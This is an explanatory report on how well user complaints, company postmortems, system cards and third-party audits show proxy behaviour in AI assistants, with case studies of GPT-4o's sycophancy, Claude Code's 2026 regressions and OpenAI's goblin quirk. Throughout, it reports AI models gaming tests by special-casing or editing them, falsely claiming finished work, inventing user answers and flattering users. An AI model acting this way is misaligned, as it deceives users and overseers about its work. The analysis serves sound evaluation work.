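# How far user reports, company postmortems, system cards and audits can be trusted as evidence of proxy behaviour in AI assistants

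## What proxy behaviour is and how the public learns of it

Proxy behaviour in an AI assistant is behaviour that satisfies a measurable stand-in for helpfulness but fails to meet the user's real need. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to write replies and, increasingly, to carry out work on a computer. Developers cannot measure helpfulness itself, so they measure things that tend to accompany it, such as the user's approval, a passed test or the look of a finished job. An assistant that earns approval has usually helped the user, but not always.

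Flattery is the example of proxy behaviour most people have met. Someone shows the assistant a business plan with an obvious flaw, and the assistant calls the plan brilliant. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. The name is not settled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions two researchers who switched to "agreeableness bias" between drafts of the same paper. Definitions also differ. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests, each using a different meaning: giving up a correct answer under pushback, siding with the user's opinions on matters such as politics, and validating people who ask for advice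 instead of guiding or challenging them. Readers can therefore make little of a percentage for sycophancy unless they know which test produced it.

Assistants that write software have a different proxy, which is passing automated tests. A developer asks for code that passes a set of tests, and the assistant writes code that returns the expected answer for each one without solving the general problem. Anthropic described this behaviour, called special-casing, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It typically followed several failed attempts at a proper solution. Sometimes the model edited the tests to match its own faulty output, and often it left a comment in the code marking the special case. Special-casing is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers of the score did not intend. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (assistants that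 edit files and run commands by themselves), includes an extreme example, a program that scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones.

An agent can also falsely claim to have finished a task. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, describe agents that reported successful uploads, tests or deployments, but the developer's next message showed otherwise. The research organisation Transluce (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a user who started a planning routine designed to interview the user and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned nothing sixteen times. After each empty result, the agent's reasoning named a choice the user had supposedly made, and the agent then saved these choices as a file of decisions for other agents to follow. The user asked where the answers had come from.

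By definition, proxy behaviour need not be intentional. Transluce counted an agent as overselling its work if a reasonable user would come away with a false impression even though the agent's own logs or reasoning contained the accurate information.

### How training on scores can produce it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. The company takes a model that has learned from general text, trains it further on examples of good replies, then has it write replies to prompts and scores them. Training uses these scores, called reward signals, to make some replies more likely than others. OpenAI combines several signals, which cover correctness, safety, fit with its written rules and whether users like the reply. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can supply the last of these. People sometimes click thumbs-up because a reply agreed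 with them, and a model trained on those clicks can learn to agree. Coding models train on test results in much the same way, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways to earn that reward without honest debugging, including looking up the original fix, modifying the tests and fitting the code to the visible tests.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when such training makes sycophancy worse. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In an invented example, a model agrees with a mistaken user 30 times in 100 before this stage, and agreeing replies have on average twice the multiplier of correcting ones. Training changes the odds of agreement from 30:70 to 60:70, so the agreement rate rises from 30% to 46%. If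 correcting replies had the larger average multiplier, the rate would fall. A model that never agreed with mistaken users would not start, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

The mechanism therefore needs an existing tendency to work on. To find where that tendency comes from, Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training, the stage that uses choices between better and worse replies. Sycophancy scores just before that stage were at least 92% of the scores just after it, and preference training raised them in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of the four rises came from one model family, OLMo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used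 the same family's training pipeline and found that preference training passed on sycophancy from the models that had generated the training data. Reward signals can therefore produce flattery without being its only source. It is hard to say how far these findings apply to ChatGPT or Claude, since their developers do not release the training data.

### Where the reports come from

Users publish screenshots of conversations and, for programming work, whole session logs. An outsider with a full log can compare the agent's claims with the output of the commands it ran. A screenshot usually leaves out the earlier messages and any standing instructions or stored memory that shaped the reply, and anyone can crop or fake one.

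Companies publish postmortems, which explain what went wrong in an incident and why. After an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, OpenAI published the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then a longer account of how it had trained and tested the update. Such postmortems draw on training records, internal evaluations, trials with a small number of users and the impressions of staff testers. Outsiders can confirm the dates and the change in the product, but they cannot inspect the reward signals or their weights, so they have to take the company's word for the explanation.

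A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model at release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company ran most of the evaluations itself and outside testers ran some of the rest. The card covers test suites, automated audits and monitoring of the model's use within the company. Outsiders can read the method, compare a card with the previous one and rerun any public tests, but they cannot recompute figures that come from private prompts and transcripts. Errors in those figures may therefore go unnoticed until the developer finds them. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May of that year, and the changelog shows that in September the company replaced incorrect numbers for a coding evaluation called Impossible Tasks.

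Third-party audits come from organisations that did not build the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, runs models on its own tasks, while Transluce grades transcripts of real programming sessions. Auditors can publish their scoring rules, as Transluce did in full, and if the transcripts are also public, outsiders can redo the grading. But auditors often rely on evidence from developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations, and the other 26 came from developers: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

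### Four questions

People who argue about proxy behaviour tend to mix up the questions of whether it happened, how often it happens, why it happened and whether it is becoming more common. A source that settles one of these questions may be no help with another.

An authentic log can show that an agent made a false claim once, but not how often it makes them. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic attributed special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning (the scored stage of training), but described its frequency only with words such as "occasionally" and "infrequently". User testing missed the behaviour, and automated classifiers detected it in training transcripts.

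The causes of proxy behaviour can be odd and invisible from outside the company. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, retells OpenAI's explanation of why several of its models kept mentioning goblins. The company had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score replies higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention them, and later models were trained on their replies. Any user could spot the goblins, but only someone with access to the reward scores could have traced them to the persona.

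Even a proper rate depends on the tasks tested. METR's 2025 post *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reports 39 reward hacks in 128 runs of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, a rate of 30.4%. But 21 of the 39 came from a single task where every run involved cheating, and without that task the rate drops to about 17%. The count is good evidence about those tasks but very weak evidence about what happens when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

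The study by Tang and colleagues is large enough to address all four questions. An AI model searched 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine, so the great majority of the episodes did happen. False or premature reports of the agent's own progress appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, and for nearly half of those the log gave no reliable basis for naming a cause. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share involving false reports grew. Because episodes became less frequent overall, the growing share alone does not show whether false reports became more or less frequent. The growth also stops being statistically significant when editor-based and command-line sessions are analysed separately, which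 suggests that some of it may reflect a changing mix of sessions.

### Rates, denominators and missing cases

The base rate of a behaviour is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of cases in which it could have occurred. Screenshots don't show that denominator, so we can't calculate a base rate from them alone.

An assistant that gives a billion responses a day would show a one-in-a-million behaviour 1,000 times a day. If one affected user in a hundred posts the result, ten new screenshots appear daily, or 3,650 a year, enough for a steady supply of alarming threads. Yet a person who gets twenty responses a day would expect to wait about 137 years to see the behaviour once. If the behaviour were a hundred times more common and users were a hundred times less likely to post it, the public would still see ten screenshots a day.

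The choice of denominator can change a figure considerably. In the study by Tang and colleagues, false progress reports make up 22.58% of the episodes that drew an objection, but the same reports amount to about 18 per hundred sessions. Transluce, working partly from the same public collection of logs, found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. It counted only flagrant or consequential cases, whether or not the user complained. All three figures describe agents that overstate what they have done, and a headline could use any of them.

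The record also suffers from selection bias, because some cases are more likely than others to enter it. The developers in the Tang study had chosen to make their logs public, and they skew towards early adopters. The study counted developers' objections, so it missed mistakes that they fixed without objecting. METR's 18 incidents from its own evaluations were those its staff found most interesting among more than 100 cheating solutions.

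User reports probably miss flattery more than any other proxy behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that agreeable answers look cooperative and kind, and so pass standard measures of helpfulness. A developer whose website is down has every reason to complain about an agent that called the deployment a success, but a user told that their business plan is brilliant may never find out that anything went wrong.

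### Four positions

Those who favour user reports argue that ordinary use turns up failures no test designer thought to look for. Defenders of company postmortems argue that only the company can connect a behaviour to the change in training that produced it. Advocates of system cards value a stated method and a known number of cases, because these yield rates that people can compare between models. Supporters of third-party audits argue that a finding deserves more trust when it comes from a body that did not build the model and has no stake in selling it.

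## The case for user reports

Users see AI assistants do work that is hard to imitate in a test, such as coding agents left running for half an hour at a time on a large codebase. Twice between August 2025 and April 2026, Claude's users complained of a decline that Anthropic's own tests did not show, and both times Anthropic eventually found real faults. The faults were in the servers and software around the model, not in anything it had learned in training, so they don't help explain proxy behaviour. But the complaints do show that users can notice changes that a company's tests miss.

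### Three bugs in August 2025

Users began reporting worse responses from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

The first, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. The second began on August 25, when a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that did not belong in the reply. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai greeting, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The third also dates from late August, when a change to the way Claude picks its next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes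 removed the most probable word from consideration. Whether this happened depended on what other operations the server was running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A user could therefore have posted a screenshot of a real failure that nobody else could reproduce.

Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It can then pass a test that checks only the final answer, despite mistakes that a programmer watching the screen would see. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the failures people were describing. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers, but nobody immediately connected the two.

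Besides alerting Anthropic to problems, user reports helped it decide where to apply a fix. Anthropic first saw the compiler bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and rolled back the change there on September 4. It then noticed that users of an older model, Opus 3, were reporting problems consistent with the same bug, and rolled back the change there too on September 12.

### Rare per request, common per user

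The routing bug initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, which could explain the outcry.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose each request has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong place, independently of the others. The chance that 45 requests in a row all go to the right place is 0.992^45, or about 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance of at least one fault. Forty-five requests isn't many for a coding agent, which may send a new one after each file it reads or command it runs.

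The traffic change on August 29 raised the error rate, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. At that rate, two independent requests have a 29% chance of producing at least one error, and twenty have a 97% chance.

But the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. If 100 users send 45 requests each, a 0.8% error rate means that 36 of their 4,500 requests go wrong. Scattered at random, those 36 faults reach about 30 people, most of whom get just one. In runs of twelve, they reach only three people, with twelve faults each. The higher rates in late August therefore raised the share of users affected, while stickiness lowered it and made the problem much worse for those who were affected. Anthropic did not publish the number of requests per user or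 the length of the bad runs, so the 45-request calculation shows only that the two percentages are compatible.

The routing bug's uneven reach also explains why users contradicted each other. About seven in ten Claude Code users were never affected, while some of the others were affected repeatedly. On Google's cloud platform, the bug affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so a customer there could have tested Claude all week and found nothing wrong. People who called the complaints imaginary and people who called Claude unusable may both have described their own experience accurately.

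### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The next wave of complaints came in early 2026. Much of it was about Claude Code, but some users noticed a similar decline in other products that ran Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that many developers and heavy users complained that Claude increasingly failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complicated work. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes people on X, GitHub and Reddit swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed.

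In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a more systematic report as a public bug report on GitHub, where Anthropic collects reports about Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as dating the decline to February. She also complained that Claude claimed to have completed tasks when it had not, which is a standard case of proxy behaviour.

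The analysis attached to her complaint is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Ben Vanik, an engineer, posted it under the username benvanik and noted that Claude had produced it from his data. Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's computer, and the analysis covers 6,852 of these transcripts from January 30 to April 1, 2026. They contain 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command) and 17,871 thinking blocks (reasoning the model writes before it acts).

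The main finding was that Claude had begun to edit code without reading it first.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Vanik had also written a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. It searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "not caused by my changes", and if it finds one, prompts the agent to keep working. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and, according to the analysis, not once before.

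Claude Code had stopped storing the text of the model's reasoning in early March, and benvanik's report attributes the decline to a cut in reasoning that this redaction then hid from users. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, disputed the report's account of the redaction. Writing as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, he said that it changed only what users could see, not how much the model reasoned. But he named two other changes that could have reduced the reasoning. On February 9 Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each step. On March 3 it had lowered the default "effort" setting from high to medium and shown users a message about it.

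Laurenzo replied that her team had been using the maximum effort setting for some time and still had the problem, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an unsigned blog post.

Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed three causes, which had also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork:

- On March 4 (Cherny had written March 3) the company lowered the default effort, because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
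- On March 26 it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in most final replies. It removed the instruction on April 20.

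Anthropic's tests had not helped much. It began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. The March 26 bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and trials by employees. An unrelated display experiment suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop showed up only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, in one of them.

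The first change is a slightly different case, because Anthropic had already measured the loss that users reported. Its tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less capable, and the company judged that faster replies were worth it, but users found the loss substantial.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that those problems were in the harness, not the models. That seems right about the complaints as a whole, but it is less clear that Anthropic's three causes explain what Laurenzo's team saw.

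### How well the two accounts fit

The first difficulty is that most of the decline came before the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem, which dates from March 4. In the weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the first full week of February to 2.8 in the week of February 16, and to 1.6 at the end of March. About two-thirds of that fall happened before March began.

Adaptive thinking fits the February decline better, but it makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. Cherny wrote that it came with the launch of a new model, Opus 4.6, on February 9. The analysis's baseline for reasoning length runs from January 30 to February 8. Much of that baseline may therefore come from an earlier model or an earlier way of reasoning, and the decline might reflect a difference between two products more than one product getting worse. The baseline is also very short, because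 Claude had deleted Vanik's logs for most of January. The ratio was 21.8 reads per edit in the first partial week, which covers three days in January and February, and then fell to 6.3 within the analysis's "good" period, so it evidently can change a lot for reasons unrelated to any fault.

The estimate of hidden reasoning is more solid than it might sound. Of the 17,871 thinking blocks, 10,725 had lost their text, but every block also carries a signature, an attached string of characters. In the 7,146 blocks with visible text, longer signatures went with longer reasoning (the correlation was 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect match), so Claude used the signatures to estimate the length of the rest. This assumes that the relationship between signature length and reasoning length stayed the same after the redaction, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. But the big drop doesn't depend on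 that assumption, because the text was still visible in every block in late February, when the estimated median length had already fallen to about 720 characters from about 2,200 in the baseline. Cherny's point about the redaction therefore doesn't apply to this drop.

The estimate hardly moved after that. It was about 560 characters in the first days of March, before the default effort changed, and about 600 after March 12, as one would expect if the user had already chosen his own setting. On Hacker News' *Issue* thread, a user called noxa, who claimed authorship of the analysis, wrote that he had maximum effort on and adaptive thinking off. If those settings were in place throughout, neither the new default nor adaptive thinking explains the decline in his data. The bug of March 26 overlaps with only the last week of that data, and the word limits came later. Anthropic confirmed that Claude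 Code had got worse that spring, but it may not have found the cause of the problems reported by the users with the best records.

The stop hook is the weakest part of the analysis. Its count of zero before March 8 is meaningful only if it was already running then, and the report doesn't say when it was created. The report does say that the hook was unnecessary during the good period and that Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, which suggests that he wrote it after the trouble had started. Another row in the same table lists six occasions before March 8 when the user had to correct Claude for dodging responsibility, so the behaviour was not wholly new. Searching the older transcripts for the hook's phrases would be an easy way to settle whether they appeared before March 8.

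The hook's numbers don't add up either. The five categories of violation sum to 149 and the daily counts to 176, but the stated total is 173. For February, the report also lists 5,608 prompts typed by the user but only 1,498 requests to Claude. Since each prompt normally needs at least one request, the February log is probably incomplete, and the report's claim of an 80-fold rise in requests by March is unreliable. Such figures also pick up new errors when others repeat them. *The Claude Code Nerf* compares Vanik's estimated March usage of $42,121 with his $400 subscription and gives the ratio as 122, which is the report's figure for the rise from February to March. The correct ratio is about 105.

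None of this overturns the fall in reads per edit, which is large and appears in several related measures. But the logs appear to come from one very unusual developer, who was writing low-level systems code, at times with more than 50 agents at once. In early March, the developer went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. A change in workload like that could alter how often an agent reads before it edits. One commenter on Hacker News suggested that agents adding 100,000 lines of code in a weekend might have produced a codebase too tangled for any agent to work on. TechRadar reported that Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences, but colleagues share code, conventions and opinions, so they aren't independent witnesses.

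Other heavy users in the thread had noticed nothing. Several of them broke their work into small pieces or made Claude research and plan before it edited, which would have hidden a tendency to edit without reading. Vanik's logs can show that something changed in his work, but not how many other users had the same problem.

### Complaints that nobody confirmed

A list of complaints that companies later acknowledged leaves out those that faded away, so these episodes can't show that users are always right in the end. *The Claude Code Nerf* comes close to that conclusion, listing earlier waves of complaint about Claude and saying there was a real bug each time. But it also recalls a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that people complain constantly about Claude getting worse although the models mostly do not change. If people complain whether or not a model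 has got worse, the existence of complaints is very weak evidence that it has.

A 2023 dispute over GPT-4 shows how hard it can be to test users' complaints. Users had been saying for weeks that the model was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions and found that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so the scores reflected a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of mathematical ability. The share of code that would run also dropped, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. That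 was still a real problem for users whose software couldn't handle the marks.

Users can correctly notice that a model has changed but be wrong about the cause. In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and left code unfinished. A popular theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by telling the model that it was either May or December, and reported that the December replies were about 5% shorter. When the researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the test, he found no significant difference. Still, in January 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce "laziness", meaning cases where the model did not finish a task.

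The same caution applies to noxa's claim that Anthropic was cutting Claude's reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic wrote in its April postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it would be expected to write that whether or not the claim was true. However, benvanik's own data give the claim little support. After March 8, estimated reasoning was about 18% shorter in the evening and overnight than in working hours, the opposite of what users had predicted. The report still argues for rationing, citing differences between individual hours, but the most extreme hour is based on only 13 thinking blocks.

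Sceptics in the thread pointed to MarginLab, an independent tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 problems a day from a standard programming set and showed no decline in early April. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to reach about 13.8% to be statistically significant in a single day's results, 4.8% in a week's, and 2.3% in four weeks' (1,400 problems). The word limits of April lasted four days. If they lowered scores by 3% on the tracker's problems, as they did on one of Anthropic's evaluations, the tracker had almost no chance of detecting the drop. The medium-effort default lasted almost five weeks, so a normal monthly score would be better evidence that it did little harm on problems of this kind. The tracker can detect a slow decline, since in January qwesr123 pointed to a significant drop of about 4% over a month in *Claude Code daily benchmarks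 for degradation tracking*.

Users can also be expected to complain when a model hasn't changed. As a commenter on Hacker News observed, people tend to judge a model by the best results they have had from it and to regard anything less as degradation. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 70% of tasks and never changes. Out of 1,000 new users who give it five tasks each, about 168 will see five successes in a row. Around 140 of those will then see at least one failure in their next five tasks, so to them the assistant will seem to have got worse. One user in the Claude Code thread compared his recent logs with older ones and found that he was swearing at Claude about twice as often per message. He wrote that either the model or his patience had degraded.

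### What made a report useful

One exchange during the Claude Code episode shows how useful a detailed report can be. A user sent Anthropic the identifiers of five sessions in which Claude had made things up, and Cherny read the transcripts. Anthropic's records confirmed that every request had been sent at high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a software version or a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some steps, and suggested turning it off. A user in the same discussion did so and soon posted new sessions with similar failures, though others said the change had helped. Anthropic's April postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause, so when it appeared, the best-documented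 complaints of the spring still had no full public explanation.

With the transcripts, someone with access to the company's records could rule out one cause and point to another, which a thousand posts calling Claude stupid would not have made possible. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible. Bugs that come and go, as the compiler bug did in 2025, are hard to reproduce, but a session identifier or a full log can partly substitute for a reproducible example. Dates also help a company match complaints to its records. Anthropic might have found the routing problem sooner if it had compared the complaints of August 29 with its list of changes for that day.

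Records from before a decline are the hardest evidence for users to supply afterwards, because few people keep careful records of an assistant that is working well. noxa warned other users that Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a few weeks unless they change a setting. Vanik's analysis deserves debate because he had some logs from before the decline, though their small number is the main reason to doubt it. People who use a chat assistant in a browser are usually worse off, since the company holds the full record and they have only what they thought to save.

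## The case for company postmortems

The company that built an assistant has records that even a user with a perfect log lacks, namely earlier versions of the model, the replies it wrote during training, the score each reply earned and everyone else's conversations. If proxy behaviour comes from training, it comes from those replies and scores, so the company can look for the cause directly, while outsiders have to guess at it from the finished product. The company can also look for problems that nobody has reported publicly. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to find and diagnose a model's mistakes from how users respond to them.

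OpenAI has explained two learned behaviours at length: GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 and its later models' tendency to mention goblins. The goblin account is much better evidence, although the flattery mattered far more.

### The April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that, according to OpenAI, had each looked beneficial on their own. They included fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and better use of feedback. The feedback changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

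The new version then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before anyone outside uses it, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their preferences between pairs of replies and their usage patterns. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

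OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over the testers' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Willison's favourite example of the new version's behaviour came from Reddit, where a user had pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the user, recommended putting $30,000 into it. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

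In its first post, published that week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" but did not explain how the feedback had produced flattery or why the tests had missed it. Willison called the post "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, published on May 2, which gave most of the details above, and compared it to a good engineering postmortem of a service outage. The second post is better evidence partly because it is easier to contradict. It names a reward signal, a missing test and a disputed decision, so a former employee who remembered any of these differently could have told a reporter.

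The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled them when A/B tests showed users coming back. This supports the sequence of events in OpenAI's post, but by then the post had been public for about half a year, so the employees' accounts may not be independent of it. The newspaper's account is also less flattering than OpenAI's, in which users simply liked the model. The Decoder took the investigation to show that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT for engagement. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, had already rejected the idea that the company made the model sycophantic on purpose.

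OpenAI promised to let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to its testers and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. There has since been at least one sign that OpenAI took the first promise seriously. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission.

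### The missing rate

Neither of the 2025 posts gives a rate of sycophancy before, during or after the update. OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, but it had the conversations. Once it knew what to look for, it could have counted flattering replies in a sample from each version.

No outsider appears to have published a rate for the withdrawn version either. It was in use for about three and a half days by Lambert's count, which left little time to build a test. Thacker (2025) presented a sycophancy benchmark in *Introducing the Glazing Score* on April 30, but the text of the post gives no score for the withdrawn version. One of the benchmark's questions assumes that plants grow better when people talk to them and asks whether the tone matters, to see if the model challenges the premise. Even Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, could only ask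 in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them.

Outsiders have probably lost the chance to find out. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that it also removed chatgpt-4o-latest, which had given developers access to ChatGPT's version of the model. OpenAI's claim of progress with GPT-5 doesn't help much. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company said GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, which could mean a fall from 30% to 9% or from 3% to 0.9%.

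Without a rate, it is also hard to tell what caused the flattery. If it dropped sharply when the old version returned, the cause was somewhere in the update. But the rollback removed several changes at once, so we can't tell whether the thumbs signal was responsible. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt the night before the rollback, which could explain part of any drop.

The trouble seems to have started before the late-April update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that company leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Two husbands quoted in Futurism's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis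 Began?* traced their wives' delusions to April 10, when OpenAI greatly expanded ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Sycophancy rates for each version that spring would show whether the late-April update caused a sudden increase or added to a gradual one.

OpenAI was properly cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and writing that each of the changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Lambert, an outsider, made the plausible guess that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict the clicks and that this reward had proved too easy to exploit.

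It isn't clear how new training on clicks was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never done it before, since it had been collecting clicks for a couple of years. But in its first post, OpenAI had described such feedback as part of how it teaches its models.

Other people tend to leave out the caution when they repeat the story. *Invisible Saboteurs*, a 2025 study of how sycophantic assistants mislead beginners, reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to the thumbs signal and does not mention the other changes.

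### Where the goblins came from

The goblin story reached the public in late April 2026, when people noticed that OpenAI had instructed its coding agent, Codex, never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Many people offered theories, and Bowman's *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected several, including that the people rating replies loved goblins, and that the model had picked up programmers' habit of calling strange bugs "cursed".

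Bowman also asked GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G, and it answered "giraffe" every time. It never mentioned a goblin across ten openings for a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The older GPT-5.2 used the word most, choosing "goblin" in eight of ten replies when asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending in "n". Bowman concluded that the results were evidence against human feedback in training as the cause, and thought the coding persona was more likely. OpenAI's explanation turned out to be closer to a guess by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had suspected a quirk of the training process.

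The tests were reasonable, but most of them asked for a one-word answer, which left little room for the models to show their habit of using goblins in metaphors. Arena, a site that collects people's comparisons of chatbots, was more successful because it had its own traffic to examine. It published a plot of the GPT models' use of such words over time and confirmed that the habit was real, but it could not trace the cause.

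OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated user complaints in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

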